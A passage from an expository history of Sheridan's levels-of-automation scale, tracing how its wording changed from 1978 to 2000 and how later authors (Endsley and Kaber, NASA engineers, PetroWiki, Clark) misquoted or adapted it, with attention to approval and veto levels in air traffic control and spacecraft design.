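Level 3 has a different meaning in each of the four lists. In the first it is a recommendation, in the second an action that goes ahead unless someone objects, in the third a shortlist and in the fourth a ranking. At level 9, the computer may still inform the operator in the two ten-level lists, but it ignores the operator in the list for controllers.

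Sheridan used the 2014 numbers in the same article, writing that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were beginning to appear at controllers' workstations, which did not yet have the kind of automation long familiar in cockpits. His statement also holds under the 1992 wording, because levels 2 to 5 run from offering options to acting with approval in both lists. In the telerobot essay's six-step list, those levels would have included machines that act without asking anyone.

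The article also describes a case that no version of the scale handles well. In 2013 an Asiana airliner descending towards San Francisco got below its intended path, and its airspeed fell. The pilot's actions had put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled the speed. According to the accident report that Sheridan quotes, neither the two pilots nor the observer with them noticed the change, and the aircraft hit the sea wall short of the runway. The levels specify whether a computer informs the person but not whether the person takes the information in, which Sheridan had been writing about since 1980.

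### The 2017 book

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan put the levels in their own table, in the same chapter as the Fitts list, and this time he credited them to the 1978 report. He described them as "what has come to be known as levels of automation", although "levels of automation" was already in the title of the 1978 table. In the telerobot essay he had called them degrees. He also remarked that a taxonomy of levels "can take many different forms", as it does in his own publications.

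Other people therefore had no fixed text to quote. Sheridan had changed the number of levels, the meaning of several of them and the kind of work they applied to. In the telerobot essay and the *HindSight* article, he did so without pointing to an earlier version or explaining the differences. So anyone who uses a level number has to cite the particular list as well as Sheridan's name. The changes also make copying mistakes harder to recognize. A nine-level scale under his name may be an exact copy of the table he gave to air traffic controllers, even though it looks like a ten-level scale with a line missing.

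## The 2000 article that most people quote

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the scale its most quoted wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a twelve-page article that came out in May 2000 in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*. The article is about how much of a job to automate. It divides automation into four types and prints the ten levels on its second page, as a scale for one of them. Parasuraman and Wickens, psychologists who studied how people perform alongside automated equipment, had helped edit a 1998 report on air traffic control that contained almost the same table.

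### What the air traffic control panel needed

That report, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), came from a panel that studied the system at the request of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. Airlines wanted more flights through the same airspace and fewer delays, and engineers had proposed computers that would take over some of the controllers' work. The panel assumed that controllers must still be able to step in when software fails, and to direct traffic by hand if the automation stops altogether.

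The National Research Council panel cared so much about the degree of automation because of what it predicted about failures. Automation lets more aircraft fly closer together, which probably leaves less time to act when something goes wrong. Controllers also respond more slowly, because they lose some skill at tasks they no longer do themselves and know less about each aircraft in denser traffic. The panel concluded that safety after a failure depends on how far the time available exceeds the time the controller needs. It acknowledged that nobody knew how much skill controllers would lose.

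The National Research Council's earlier report, *Flight to the Future* (1997), used the ten levels to show that automation comes in degrees, and treated them as a scale for any function. Its panel suggested that most people would want an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or higher, and a baby-sitting robot at level 1 or 2 if they wanted one at all. The panel found no simple answer for complex systems. An alarm clock does one job, but an air traffic controller's computer might collect radar data, predict a collision, propose a change of course and transmit it to the pilot. A controller could reasonably welcome a computer that collects the data and object to one that transmits the instruction.

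### The panel's three scales

In the 1998 report, the panel kept the ten levels but applied them only to decisions and the selection of actions, which it thought they described best. It added one scale for gathering information and another for carrying out actions. It also limited how far decisions should be automated, depending on how uncertain and risky the task is.

The information scale has no numbered steps. A system ranks high if it has all six features on the panel's list, in the middle if it has some, and low if it has none. Three of the features are filtering the data, for example by greying out aircraft that do not matter at the moment, sending each item only to the people who need it, and transforming the data, for example by using two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to work out how soon they would meet. The other three are estimating how reliable the information is,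 checking one sensor against another, and understanding requests, ideally in ordinary language. Counting features is a rough method because a system that only filters and a system that only cross-checks its sensors would both rank in the middle, although only the filter can hide an aircraft from the controller.

The action scale has two settings, manual and automatic. If the computer suggests a clearance (an instruction or permission for a pilot), the controller can implement it manually by speaking it over the radio, or automatically by sending it as a digital message with a single keystroke. The panel applied this scale only at levels 2 to 4 of the decision scale, because it thought the controller no longer had a manual option at the higher levels.

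The limit on automated decisions rests on a comparison between two everyday tasks. If a computer hands an aircraft over to the next controller, the consequences are predictable and the risk is low. If it sends a clearance to the aircraft, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction wrongly. The National Research Council panel made separate recommendations for each kind of function:

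| Function | Recommended automation |
|---|---|
| gathering and presenting information | high, as long as it is reliable |
| decisions with little uncertainty or risk | high |
| decisions with more uncertainty or risk | up to level 4, at which the computer suggests one option |
| carrying out an action that the computer has suggested or shortlisted | manual or spoken |

The advice on carrying out actions leaves the controller some work on purpose. A controller who has to say the clearance aloud is more likely to review it first than one who only presses a key. The panel similarly recommended that pilots actively choose to load an instruction from the ground into the flight computer.

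Designers could go above level 4 for risky decisions only with safeguards against loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and with a way to recover from failures. The panel also thought designers who introduced highly automated decisions should consider letting users adjust the degree of automation to their workload. The safeguards apply above level 4 in the report's full conclusions but "at or above" it in the summary. The difference affects a tool that suggests a single way to keep two aircraft apart, and the panel considered decision aids for that purpose especially urgent.

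The panel also wrote that its scales "are not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations". This is hard to reconcile with a rule that automation should not go beyond level 4, because a maximum level only makes sense if the levels are ordered. However, the rule doesn't require all ten levels to be in order, only a distinction between a computer that suggests actions and one that executes them.

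### The four types

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens turned the panel's three scales into a general model with four types of automation. One type, information acquisition, is the collection and selection of data. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner whose engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but to avoid distracting the pilots, the automation does not ring the bell until the aircraft has climbed to perhaps 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which they must commit to taking off.

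Information analysis means drawing something new from the data, such as a prediction. A laptop does this when it estimates its remaining battery life, as does a cockpit display that colours the terrain ahead by its height relative to the aircraft. The panel had included such calculations in its information scale, but the article made them a separate type.

Decision selection is choosing among possible actions, and action implementation is carrying out the choice. The photocopier that sorts and staples is this article's example of action implementation. The panel had allowed only two settings for action implementation, manual and automatic. In the 2000 model, each of the four types has a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be at a different point on each.

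Earlier researchers had also rated automation on more than one dimension. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a 1987 scheme by Earl Wiener, a specialist in cockpit automation, with separate dimensions for how much the computer monitors and how much it controls. The 2000 model went further by covering the work from the arrival of data to the final action.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, gave his own account of where the idea came from. The title suggests that he dated it to 1997, when the panel published its first report, and not to the 2000 article. He called the types "stages", which implies a sequence. He also discussed degree of automation, a measure that combines stage and level, and answered some of the engineer David Kaber's doubts about its use in design.

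### How a designer chooses

The model's main criterion is how a given type and level of automation affects the people who work with it. Parasuraman and colleagues put this first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new things to coordinate. The most important effects are changes in mental workload (how much effort the task takes), changes in situation awareness (how well the operator understands what is going on), complacency (failing to check automation that usually works) and skill degradation (losing abilities the operator no longer uses).

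The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The National Research Council panel had urged caution about reliability figures, because a figure such as 0.997 is only an average with uncertainty that can be large, and because analysts leave out events they cannot foresee. The panel's example was a construction worker whose digger cut the power to the radar centre that handles air traffic around New York. Reliability is even harder to estimate for software and human operators. A designer who began with reliability would base the choice of level on some of the least certain numbers available.

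The article's abstract describes the model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far, which is a strong claim for a qualitative model. The criteria can conflict, because a tool that reduces a controller's workload may also weaken the skill needed when the tool fails. The model identifies the effects a designer should look for, but the designer still has to decide how much lost skill to accept in return for a lighter workload.

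### One tool through all four types

The following example of a tool that helps a controller keep two aircraft apart shows how the types fit together. It combines features that the panel described.

The tool first acquires information. It takes positions from the radars, checks the radars against each other, highlights two aircraft on converging courses and greys out the rest. This saves the controller from searching the screen, but it encourages the controller to stop looking at the grey aircraft. If the tool wrongly greys out a third aircraft, the controller may send one of the highlighted pair towards it. Reliability therefore matters a great deal even at this stage, where the tool makes no decisions about flying.

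For information analysis, the tool calculates how soon the two aircraft would meet and converts that time into a priority score, which puts the most urgent pair at the top of the list. The controller still decides what to do, but the score influences which problem gets attention first.

The next step is to choose an action. At level 2 the tool would list all the possible manoeuvres, at level 3 it would shorten the list, and at level 4 it might suggest that the first aircraft turn left. Each step reduces the controller's workload but also gives the controller less practice at finding manoeuvres. At level 6 the tool would order the turn unless the controller vetoed it in time. The controller would have to judge the manoeuvre quickly, perhaps after months of hardly ever working one out. Since a mistake could cause a collision, the tool would go no higher than level 4 under the panel's advice.

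For action implementation, the controller could either speak the instruction to turn or send it with one keystroke. A designer who followed the panel would choose speech.

The same tool might also hand aircraft over to the next controller, which is a much safer thing to automate. The two functions would have different settings:

| Type | Ordering a turn | Handing over an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| information acquisition | high: the tool highlights the pair at risk | high: the tool detects that the aircraft is near the boundary |
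| information analysis | high: it predicts when the pair would meet | high: it predicts when the aircraft will cross |
| decision selection | at most level 4: it suggests one turn | level 7 or above: it decides on the handover |
| action implementation | manual: the controller speaks | automatic: the tool transfers the aircraft |

A single level for the whole tool would be wrong for at least one column. The table also allows more precise disagreements. For instance, a controllers' union could accept both information rows but refuse the automatic handover.

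Practitioners often use much coarser divisions. According to Gawron, some aircraft operators recognize only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and using the autopilot with the flight computer for hours. Each level describes a whole way of flying, so none shows who chose the route or checked the data.

### A scale for one type only

The ten-level list covers only one of the four types of automation. In Gawron's copy, the table is titled "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". Parasuraman and colleagues gave the other types their own continuums. Most of the ten levels make sense only when there is an action to choose. Level 6, for example, gives the human a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out, which has no clear equivalent in information acquisition. A few levels can be stretched to fit other types, since a filter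 also narrows things down to a few.

Readers nevertheless began to use the numbers for other types of automation. Three years after the article appeared, Inagaki put the collision warning in airliners at level 4 for action implementation as well as for decisions, because the warning system cannot move the controls. At level 4 a computer suggests one alternative, which accurately describes the warning's part in the decision. For action implementation, the rating means only that the pilots move the controls, and the panel's word "manual" would have been clearer.

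The boundary between selecting an action and carrying it out is also unclear within the list itself, because levels 5 to 7 describe both. For example, a controller might send the computer's suggested clearance with one keystroke. On the panel's scales this is level 4 with automatic implementation, but it also fits level 5, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. In 1978 these levels differed in whether the person or the computer started the action, a difference that mostly disappears when one key both approves the suggestion and starts the action.

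This overlap came from putting an old list that included execution into a model that made action implementation a separate type. A designer had to decide whether "executes" in the ten levels still counted.

### The 2000 table beside the 1992 wording

The 2000 table is close to the list in Sheridan's 1992 book, but several small words differ. The comparison below uses Inagaki's copy of the 1992 list and Gawron's copy of the 2000 table.

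| Level | 1992 | 2000 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the person must "do it all" | the person is responsible for "all decisions and actions" | The line names both parts of the work. |
| 2 | "action alternatives, and" | "decision/action alternatives, or" | Levels 3 and 4 no longer include the complete set of options. |
| 3 | "down to a few, or" | the same | None. |
| 4 | "suggests one, and" | "suggests one alternative" | The reader has to supply the link to level 5. |
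| 5 | acts if the person approves | the same | None. |
| 6 | limited time to veto | the same | None. |
| 7 | ends with "or" | has no conjunction | The reader has to work out that level 8 is an alternative. |
| 8 | "after execution only if he asks" | "only if asked" | The line no longer mentions that the computer has acted. |
| 9 | "after execution if" the computer decides to | "only if" the computer decides to | The line no longer mentions that the computer has acted. |
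| 10 | "decides everything and acts" | "decides everything, acts" | None. |

The most visible change is that the 2000 table runs from level 10 at the top, beside the word "High", to level 1 at the bottom, beside "Low". This order makes sense for a scale, but lines 2 to 9 are still pieces of one sentence, which now runs from the bottom up. A reader starting at the top goes from level 10, where the computer ignores the person, to line 9, where it informs the person only if it decides to. Line 9 has no subject, so a reader could mistake it for a qualification of level 10.

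Replacing "and" with "or" at level 2 changes the meaning more than any other edit. Under the 1992 "and", a level 4 computer had to show the complete set of options as well as suggest one. Inagaki used the 1992 list to place the collision warning at level 4, but the warning shows no other options, so strictly it did not qualify. With "or", a level 4 computer can suggest one action without offering the complete set, so his classification is correct. The change also brings level 4 closer to its 1978 meaning.

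Levels 8 and 9 no longer include "after execution", which in 1992 at least showed that an action had taken place. Without it, those lines are even less suitable for quoting alone.

Most of these changes predate the article. The panel's 1998 table already has the reversed order, "or" at level 2 and the shorter reporting lines. It also has an "and" at the end of line 7, which Gawron's copy of the 2000 table lacks. If the "and" joins line 7 to line 8 above it, the computer always informs the person and informs the person only on request. If it joins line 7 to line 6 below it, the computer acts automatically and also allows time for a veto. The 1992 "or" avoided both problems. Gawron's copy may contain small errors, since it has "approved" in line 5 and "make" in line 1, where the 1998 table has "approves" and "take", so any argument that depends on a single word should be checked against the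 article itself.

The 1992 wording may also be older than 1992. In 1997 the National Research Council panel printed nearly the same ten lines, from low to high, and credited them to a 1987 publication by Sheridan. If the credit is right, he had probably written them before the six-step scale in his telerobot essay, and the six steps departed from a list he already had.

### Why people cite the article instead of the report

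On 29 May 2017, Google Scholar listed 2,211 citations of the 2000 article, about three times as many as of the 1978 report. The article had been in print for seventeen years and the report for thirty-nine, so the article had averaged about seven times as many citations per year. Some of that difference is because researchers publish far more papers now than they did in the 1980s. The count also includes people who cited the article for its four types and had no interest in the ten levels.

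Easier access probably helped the article become widely quoted. Before the web, a reader had to order the 1978 report or find a library that held it, while many university libraries subscribed to the journal. But access does not explain why people preferred the article to other late versions of the list, since the panel's 1998 report contains almost the same table and anyone can read it on the National Academies' website.

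The article's brevity gave it an advantage over the 1978 report, whose table runs to three pages, but not over the 1992 book, which already had the ten short lines. Sheridan's name let readers treat the 2000 table as his own revision of his scale, which was harder to do with a table from a panel. But he wrote the 1992 book alone, so his name gave people as much reason to cite the book.

The general model is a better explanation, because it applied to any system and so gave people outside Sheridan's specialism a reason to read the article, which included the list. The panel had also presented separate scales alongside the list, but in a long report about air traffic control that a designer of medical equipment would be unlikely to read.

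Two later authors show how this might have happened. In 2003 Inagaki took the four types from the article but the ten lines from the 1992 book. In 2019 Gawron took both from the article and credited it with having "identified 10 levels of automation". Two authors are a small sample, and Gawron might have cited the article simply because it was the most familiar source. She opens her paper by complaining that people have forgotten a generation of research on automation, and she set out to summarize work from 1970 to 2000, but her references do not include the 1978 report.

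## Misquoted, misattributed and adapted versions

Anyone who reprints the ten levels has to pick one of several texts, and the text does not always match the source named beside it. A reader of a condensed list credited to 1978 may think that Sheridan and Verplank wrote lines that Sheridan published years later. A few phrases show which version a list follows:

| Phrase in the list | Version |
|---|---|
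| "in plenty of time to stop it" | 1978 table |
| "do it all", "after execution only if he asks" | 1992 wording |
| "decision/action alternatives, or", "only if asked" | 2000 table, and the nearly identical table of 1998 |

A list credited to 1978 that gives the person "a restricted time to veto" comes from a later version. The misattribution matters most at levels 1 and 10, whose definitions both became narrower after 1978.

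*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003), a paper about spacecraft by three NASA engineers, reprinted ten levels and credited them to Sheridan's 1992 book. Its wording at level 1 ("do it all") and level 8 ("after execution only if he asks") matches that book.

Mistakes in other copies range from a misspelled name to a rule that lets a computer act without permission. The cases below illustrate such mistakes but don't show how often they occur, because they are not a random sample of the papers that print the scale.

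### Slips that change little

Verplank's name is sometimes misspelled. The reference list of Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gives it as "Verplanck", and PetroWiki uses both spellings within a few lines of each other. The government catalogue entry for Sheridan and Verplank's report has no "c". PetroWiki's page links to Endsley and Kaber's article, so an editor could have picked up the spelling there, although "Verplanck" is also an easy mistake to make independently. The misspelling can make a search fail but does little other harm.

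Comparing copies can also help to settle what the original contained. Cummings (2014), *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, lists the ten levels in a computer science magazine essay and credits them to the 2000 article. Gawron's copy differs from the National Research Council's 1998 table by one word in each of lines 1, 5 and 7, and Cummings has the 1998 word each time. Since Cummings also worked from the 2000 article, it probably has the 1998 words too, and the differences are probably Gawron's copying errors. Cummings made errors as well, such as "all decision and actions" in line 1.

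Cummings listed the levels from 1 to 10, so the "and" at the end of line 7 joins it to line 8. A reader new to the scale could wonder whether the computer always reports to the human or does so only when asked.

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes ten levels of automation but numbers them from 0, full manual control, to 10, which makes eleven. Its source for the levels is almost certainly the 2000 article, because it cites the same work for the four functions of automation. In the 2000 article, manual control is level 1.

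The slip is harmless in a sentence that only introduces the idea, but it would matter if someone kept the order of the levels and counted from 0. Level 4 would then be the computer that waits for approval, and level 5 the computer that acts unless the person vetoes.

### Wrong accounts of where the levels came from

When she wrote her essay, Cummings was an established researcher who directed a laboratory at Duke University that studied how people work with autonomous machines. In a short history of the subject, she described levels of automation as a range from a fully manual system to one that keeps people out entirely. She then wrote that "this framework was later expanded to include 10 LOAs" (levels of automation).

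The claim that the scale was expanded to ten levels in 2000 is wrong, because the 1978 table already had ten rows. Even readers who had never seen the 1978 report could have known that the ten levels existed before 2000, since Proud and colleagues had reprinted them from a 1992 book. "Expanded" is also wrong as a description of the text, which became shorter after 1978.

Cummings's references suggest how the mistake arose. She did not cite the 1978 report. For the general idea of levels she cited two publications by Parasuraman from 2000, one of them written with Sheridan and Wickens. Someone who starts from those works sees a ten-level table in an article from 2000 and may assume that the idea was simpler before then.

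Cummings's account is also inconsistent about the order of events. She credited the ten-level table to the 2000 article, then cited the same article for her statement that Parasuraman and his colleagues "later clarified" that the levels applied to perception, thinking and action as well as to decisions. She added that they used the same ten levels for all of these, but in the article the table's ten lines apply only to decision selection. A designer who followed her summary would have to rate a radar display on a scale that includes a veto before "automatic execution".

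None of this undermines the essay's main argument, which does not depend on whether the ten levels date from 1978 or 2000. Cummings wanted engineers to ask how uncertain a task is before automating it. She suggested automating routine skills where the sensors are reliable, and letting people and computers work together where a task takes knowledge or judgement. The scale's history does matter to anyone who cites the essay for it or wants to credit the scale correctly.

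Gawron also leaves out the 1978 report, but she did not claim that anyone had expanded an earlier scale, so adding one reference would correct her paper. Cummings's sentence would have to be rewritten.

### Rewordings that change who decides

PetroWiki prints eight levels under the heading "Sheridan and Verplank's Scale of Human-Machine Interaction (revised)", without saying who revised them. The list is closer to the 1978 table than most condensed versions are. It largely keeps the older meaning of level 1. At level 2, the person asks the computer for options and chooses one, which the 1992 and 2000 versions of that level leave out.

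The revision differs from the 1978 table in the middle and at the top. In paraphrase, the levels compare as follows:

| Level | PetroWiki's "revised" list | Nearest level in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the task, apart from the machine's operation. | 1 |
| 2 | The person asks for options and chooses. | 2 |
| 3 | The computer suggests options. | 2 |
| 4 | The computer suggests options and proposes one. | 3 |
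| 5 | The computer chooses, and acts if the person approves. | 5 |
| 6 | The computer chooses, and acts unless the person disapproves. | 6 |
| 7 | The computer chooses, acts and informs the person. | 7 |
| 8 | The computer does everything. | 10 |

PetroWiki's levels 2 and 3 seem to differ in that the person asks for suggestions at level 2 and the computer offers them unprompted at level 3. The 1978 table did not make this distinction, because in it only the person could request options. The distinction is sensible, since an unprompted warning interrupts people in a way that an answer to a question does not. But it is an addition, and a reader who trusts the heading will attribute it to Sheridan and Verplank.

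PetroWiki's list keeps the numbers and meanings of levels 5 to 7, except that it omits the notice at level 6. It is therefore fairly safe to use when discussing whether a computer may act without permission. The main risk of confusion is at level 8. In the 1978 table, a level 8 computer has to report what it did if the person asks. If a specification puts an oil pump's controller at level 8 of that table, an engineer can find out after a shutdown what the controller did, but level 8 on PetroWiki's list does not guarantee this.

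Andrew Clark's online summary of the 2000 article by Parasuraman and colleagues contains a more serious change. Clark gives the correct title, authors and year and reproduces part of the abstract, then rewrites each level as a complete sentence. Each line now makes sense on its own, and the rewriting helps at levels 2 to 4, where he adds that the person makes the choice.

At level 5, however, Clark's computer carries out its recommendation "if the human does not intervene", whereas in the 2000 table it does so if the human approves. If a controller is busy with another aircraft and says nothing, the computer sends its instruction under Clark's wording but not under the 2000 table's.

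The change also affects the next levels. At Clark's level 6, the computer starts to carry out the action and gives the person a limited time to veto it, whereas in the 2000 table the veto comes before execution. His level 7 is another veto, since the computer acts if the person does not respond in a short time. The 2000 article's level 7, at which the computer acts and then always informs the person, becomes Clark's level 8. Clark's version omits the levels at which the computer reports only on request or decides whether to report.

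Three of Clark's ten levels therefore describe a computer that acts unless someone stops it, and none describes a computer that acts only with permission. The closest is level 4, where the person may accept the recommendation or choose something else, but the computer does not carry out the choice. Because the citation is correct and each sentence is clear, a reader would notice the mistake only by comparing the list with the article.

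### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Some researchers changed the scale on purpose. Mica Endsley, who studied how well operators keep track of what their equipment is doing, made her own versions. Cummings mentions a five-point scale from 1987 in which Endsley included artificial intelligence, which then meant expert systems for cockpits. Gawron describes a scale that Endsley published with Kiris in 1995, with five levels: no automation, decision support, "consensual AI", "monitored AI" and full automation. The consensual system acts if the person agrees, and the monitored system acts unless the person vetoes. These two levels match Sheridan's approval and veto levels, but the 1995 scale has no levels for different ways of reporting to the person.

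Gawron also reports that participants in Endsley and Kiris's study gave the highest percentage of correct responses under manual control and the lowest under full automation. One worry behind such studies was the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch a machine lose track of the task and struggle to take over when it fails.

Endsley and Kaber developed their 1999 scale in response to the same problem. It has ten levels, like Sheridan's, and they cited the 1978 report, but they built their scale differently. They divided a task into four functions (monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it) and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. This allows 81 combinations, from which they selected ten levels running from manual control to full automation.

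Endsley and Kaber's ten levels have names such as "blended decision making" and "supervisory control". The second name is confusing because Sheridan used it for the general arrangement, while Endsley and Kaber used it for a single level.

The change of method let Endsley and Kaber describe work that Sheridan's later lists leave out. One example is an operator who decides alone where a robot arm should grip and leaves the movement to the computer. In their terms, the person generates and selects the options, and the computer implements the choice. They could also describe a person and a computer generating options together. The 1978 table has no level for this, since either the person or the computer finds the options.

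Both arrangements mattered when they tested the taxonomy. Thirty people worked through a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation sometimes failed. People benefited most when the computer implemented the action, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, those who had not been implementing actions themselves recovered less well. Results were significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but overall performance improved only slightly.

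These results cannot be applied to Sheridan's scale by matching level numbers. For instance, the benefit of letting the computer implement an action arises in a set-up that the 2000 table cannot represent unless the computer also suggests what to do. A reader who sees "level 3 of 10" in a summary of this experiment therefore needs to know which ten-level scale the writer means. Thirty subjects and one simulated task are also a narrow basis for advice about aircraft or power stations. But the experiment shows why Endsley and Kaber wanted a scale that separates the functions, because such a scale let them find out which function caused the harm.

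### NASA's scale for a crewed spacecraft

Proud and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center were developing a prototype flight management system called SMART (Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Re-planning Tool). They looked for a method of deciding, before anything was built, how much the system should do by itself.

In the Apollo programme, NASA left most decisions to flight controllers on the ground because computers were slow and had little memory. It kept the same arrangement for the Space Shuttle, largely to save money. Proud and colleagues argued for changing it because some decisions that protect the crew must be made in a fraction of a second, and because the planned Orbital Space Plane had to be able to launch without a crew as a rescue vehicle. They also objected to the assumption that existing spacecraft had no automation.

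NASA's engineers began with the ten levels in the 1992 book and noticed that the list mixed two questions. Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, and levels 5 to 9 concern how it is carried out. The engineers then found that the 2000 article had already separated these questions but had left approval and veto in the scale for decisions. They moved both to a scale for actions, which removed the overlap.

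They took the names of the four types from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the military strategist John Boyd's model of human decision-making. The model appealed to them because it includes feedback, so a decision can lead to another observation instead of an action. It also allows for control in the background. For example, while a spacecraft's guidance system flies the planned course, SMART would have to act only if something went wrong or was about to.

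Each of the four has its own scale of eight levels. The levels of the "decide" scale set who ranks the options and how much of the ranking the person sees. The person does all the ranking at level 1. At levels 3 and 4 the person and the computer both rank the options, with the person's result taking priority at level 3 and the computer's at level 4. From level 5 up, the computer does the ranking, and at level 8 it shows the person none of it.

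The "act" scale is closest to Sheridan's. At levels 1 and 2 the person carries out the action, with the computer as a backup at level 2. The higher levels are easy to confuse with Sheridan's because some of the same numbers have different meanings. The table compares them with the lists by PetroWiki and Clark. A dash means the list has no such level.

| What the computer does | 2000 table | PetroWiki | Clark | NASA, "act" scale |
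|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts only if the person approves | 5 | 5 | – | 3 |
| acts unless the person objects | 6 | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5 |
| acts and always reports | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| acts and reports only on request | 8 | – | – | – |
| acts and reports only in some circumstances | 9 | – | – | 7 |
| acts with no part for the person | 10 | 8 | 9, 10 | 8 |

At level 5 on NASA's scale, a spacecraft function acts unless the crew vetoes it, whereas in the 2000 table it waits for their approval. Proud and colleagues did nothing wrong in renumbering, since they printed both scales and explained the difference. But an engineer who knows only the 2000 table could misread "level 5" if it is quoted without naming the scale.

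Some of the changes affect substance as well as numbers. NASA's scale has two veto levels. At level 4 the time to object is programmed in advance, and at level 5 it depends on the circumstances. At levels 6 and 7, the person can still override the action after the computer has carried it out, which is not an option in any of Sheridan's lists. That suits a spacecraft, where a crew might be able to reverse a change of attitude but not the firing of an abort engine.

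The four scales can also produce odd combinations. If a function were at level 8 for deciding and level 3 for acting, an astronaut would have to approve a choice without seeing the ranking behind it. Proud and colleagues warned that the same number means different things on different scales. A 5 for acting, they wrote, has different costs and training requirements from a 5 for orienting.

They wrote questionnaires to choose the levels. The one for deciding has 35 questions, such as how much time is available, how well a person could understand the function, and how many lines of code it needs. The answers give the highest level that people would trust and the most cost-effective level, and the designer takes the lower of the two. If people would trust level 4 and the most cost-effective level is 6, the function stays at level 4 until tests and training persuade its users to accept more.

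When the team tried this on the Orbital Space Plane, functions used during ascent scored as more autonomous than those used in other phases of flight, and decisions scored as the least autonomous in each phase. Proud and colleagues considered the results reasonable, because an ascent leaves little time and NASA was used to people making the decisions. But results that match what the designers already believed are weak evidence that the tool works. Proud and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet calibrated it, so a result of 5 on the questionnaire did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale.

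They also called their levels "autonomy" where Sheridan had written "automation", then warned that "autonomous" was a dangerous word because people take it to mean that the computer has complete responsibility. NASA later used both words in the name of its Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, which engineers used for the Crew Exploration Vehicle. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes the tool.

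### Reviews of the many scales

Several researchers have reviewed the many published scales. Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen (2016), in *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years*, compared taxonomies from the end of the 1950s onwards to show how they differ, so that readers could choose one to suit their needs. They also discussed adaptive automation, which they saw as a new trend. A second record of the article at SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where they worked, dates it to 2015 instead of 2016.

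Some reviews of existing scales led to new ones. *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing* (2008) surveyed definitions from several fields and concluded that factories need two seven-step measures, one for physical work and one for information and thinking. Together, they distinguish a worker who lifts parts by hand while a screen shows the assembly sequence from one who uses a power tool but has to remember the sequence. Sheridan's levels concern decisions, so they would be of little use in describing the power tool. *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task* reviewed scales for operators who monitor and control equipment and found the traditional ones hard to apply directly when dividing up such work.

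Vagia and colleagues and the other reviewers compared what researchers had proposed. They did not set out to count how often people misquote Sheridan's levels, and the cases described here cannot show how often it happens. A proper count would have to start with papers that print a list of levels, since most citations do not, and compare each list with the source its author names.

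## From approval to veto: how levels 5 to 7 were reread

Approval, veto and reporting afterwards are levels 5, 6 and 7 on all of Sheridan's ten-level lists, but some adapted scales renumber them. Later researchers read these levels as describing who is in charge, and disagreed about the level at which the person stops being in charge.

Suppose the undersea arm has selected a grip on the pipe from above. What happens next depends on the level and on the operator's response:

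| Level | Operator agrees | Operator objects | Operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, approval | arm grips | arm stays still | arm stays still |
| 6, veto | arm grips | arm stays still | arm grips |
| 7, report afterwards | arm grips | arm grips | arm grips |

Levels 5 and 6 differ only in the last column. An operator may fail to respond because she agrees, is still thinking, or has not noticed the message. Whatever the reason, the arm stays still at level 5 and moves at level 6. At level 7 her opinion makes no difference to that grip, though the report afterward may help her repair any damage or take over the next grip.

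### "Plenty of time" and "a restricted time"

Sheridan changed how much time level 6 gives a person to stop the computer. In the 1978 table by Sheridan and Verplank, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 1992 wording, which Inagaki reprints, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The 2000 table and Sheridan's 2014 list on the aviation safety website SKYbrary kept the restricted time.

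The word "plenty" in the 1978 level 6 sets a minimum on the time to veto. An arm that announces its grip half a second before the claw closes is closer to level 7 of the 1978 table, but it is at level 6 under the later wordings, because half a second is a restricted time. A thirty-second window could be both plentiful and restricted. The later level 6 therefore covers most of what the 1978 level did and adds systems whose veto window is too short to use.

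The older wording is harder to apply because it requires knowing something about the operator. Ten seconds may be plenty for someone watching one arm but far too little for someone watching five. Under the newer wording, an engineer can determine the level from the design documents, but a system's level no longer guarantees that anyone can stop the machine.

The newer wording also drops the explicit requirement to inform the human. "Allows the human a restricted time" implies some notice, since nobody can veto an action without knowing about it. But a designer could claim to meet the newer wording by starting a countdown in a corner of a crowded screen.

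The Patriot missile system shows why the length of time allowed for a veto matters. It notifies the operator of a target, allows about 15 seconds for a veto, and then fires. Patriot batteries have killed three NATO airmen whose aircraft the operators did not recognize as friendly in time. The system fits the later wording of level 6 exactly, but "plenty of time" poorly describes those 15 seconds.

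### Consent and exception

Researchers often call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, used both terms for ways pilots can supervise an aircraft's computers.

Management by exception comes from business, where a manager lets her staff handle routine matters and expects them to bring her the unusual ones. At level 6 the person has to find the unusual cases herself. If a controller's tool orders a hundred sensible turns and one dangerous turn, it announces them all in the same way, because nothing in its calculations marks the dangerous one as wrong. The controller must check every turn or risk missing the dangerous one.

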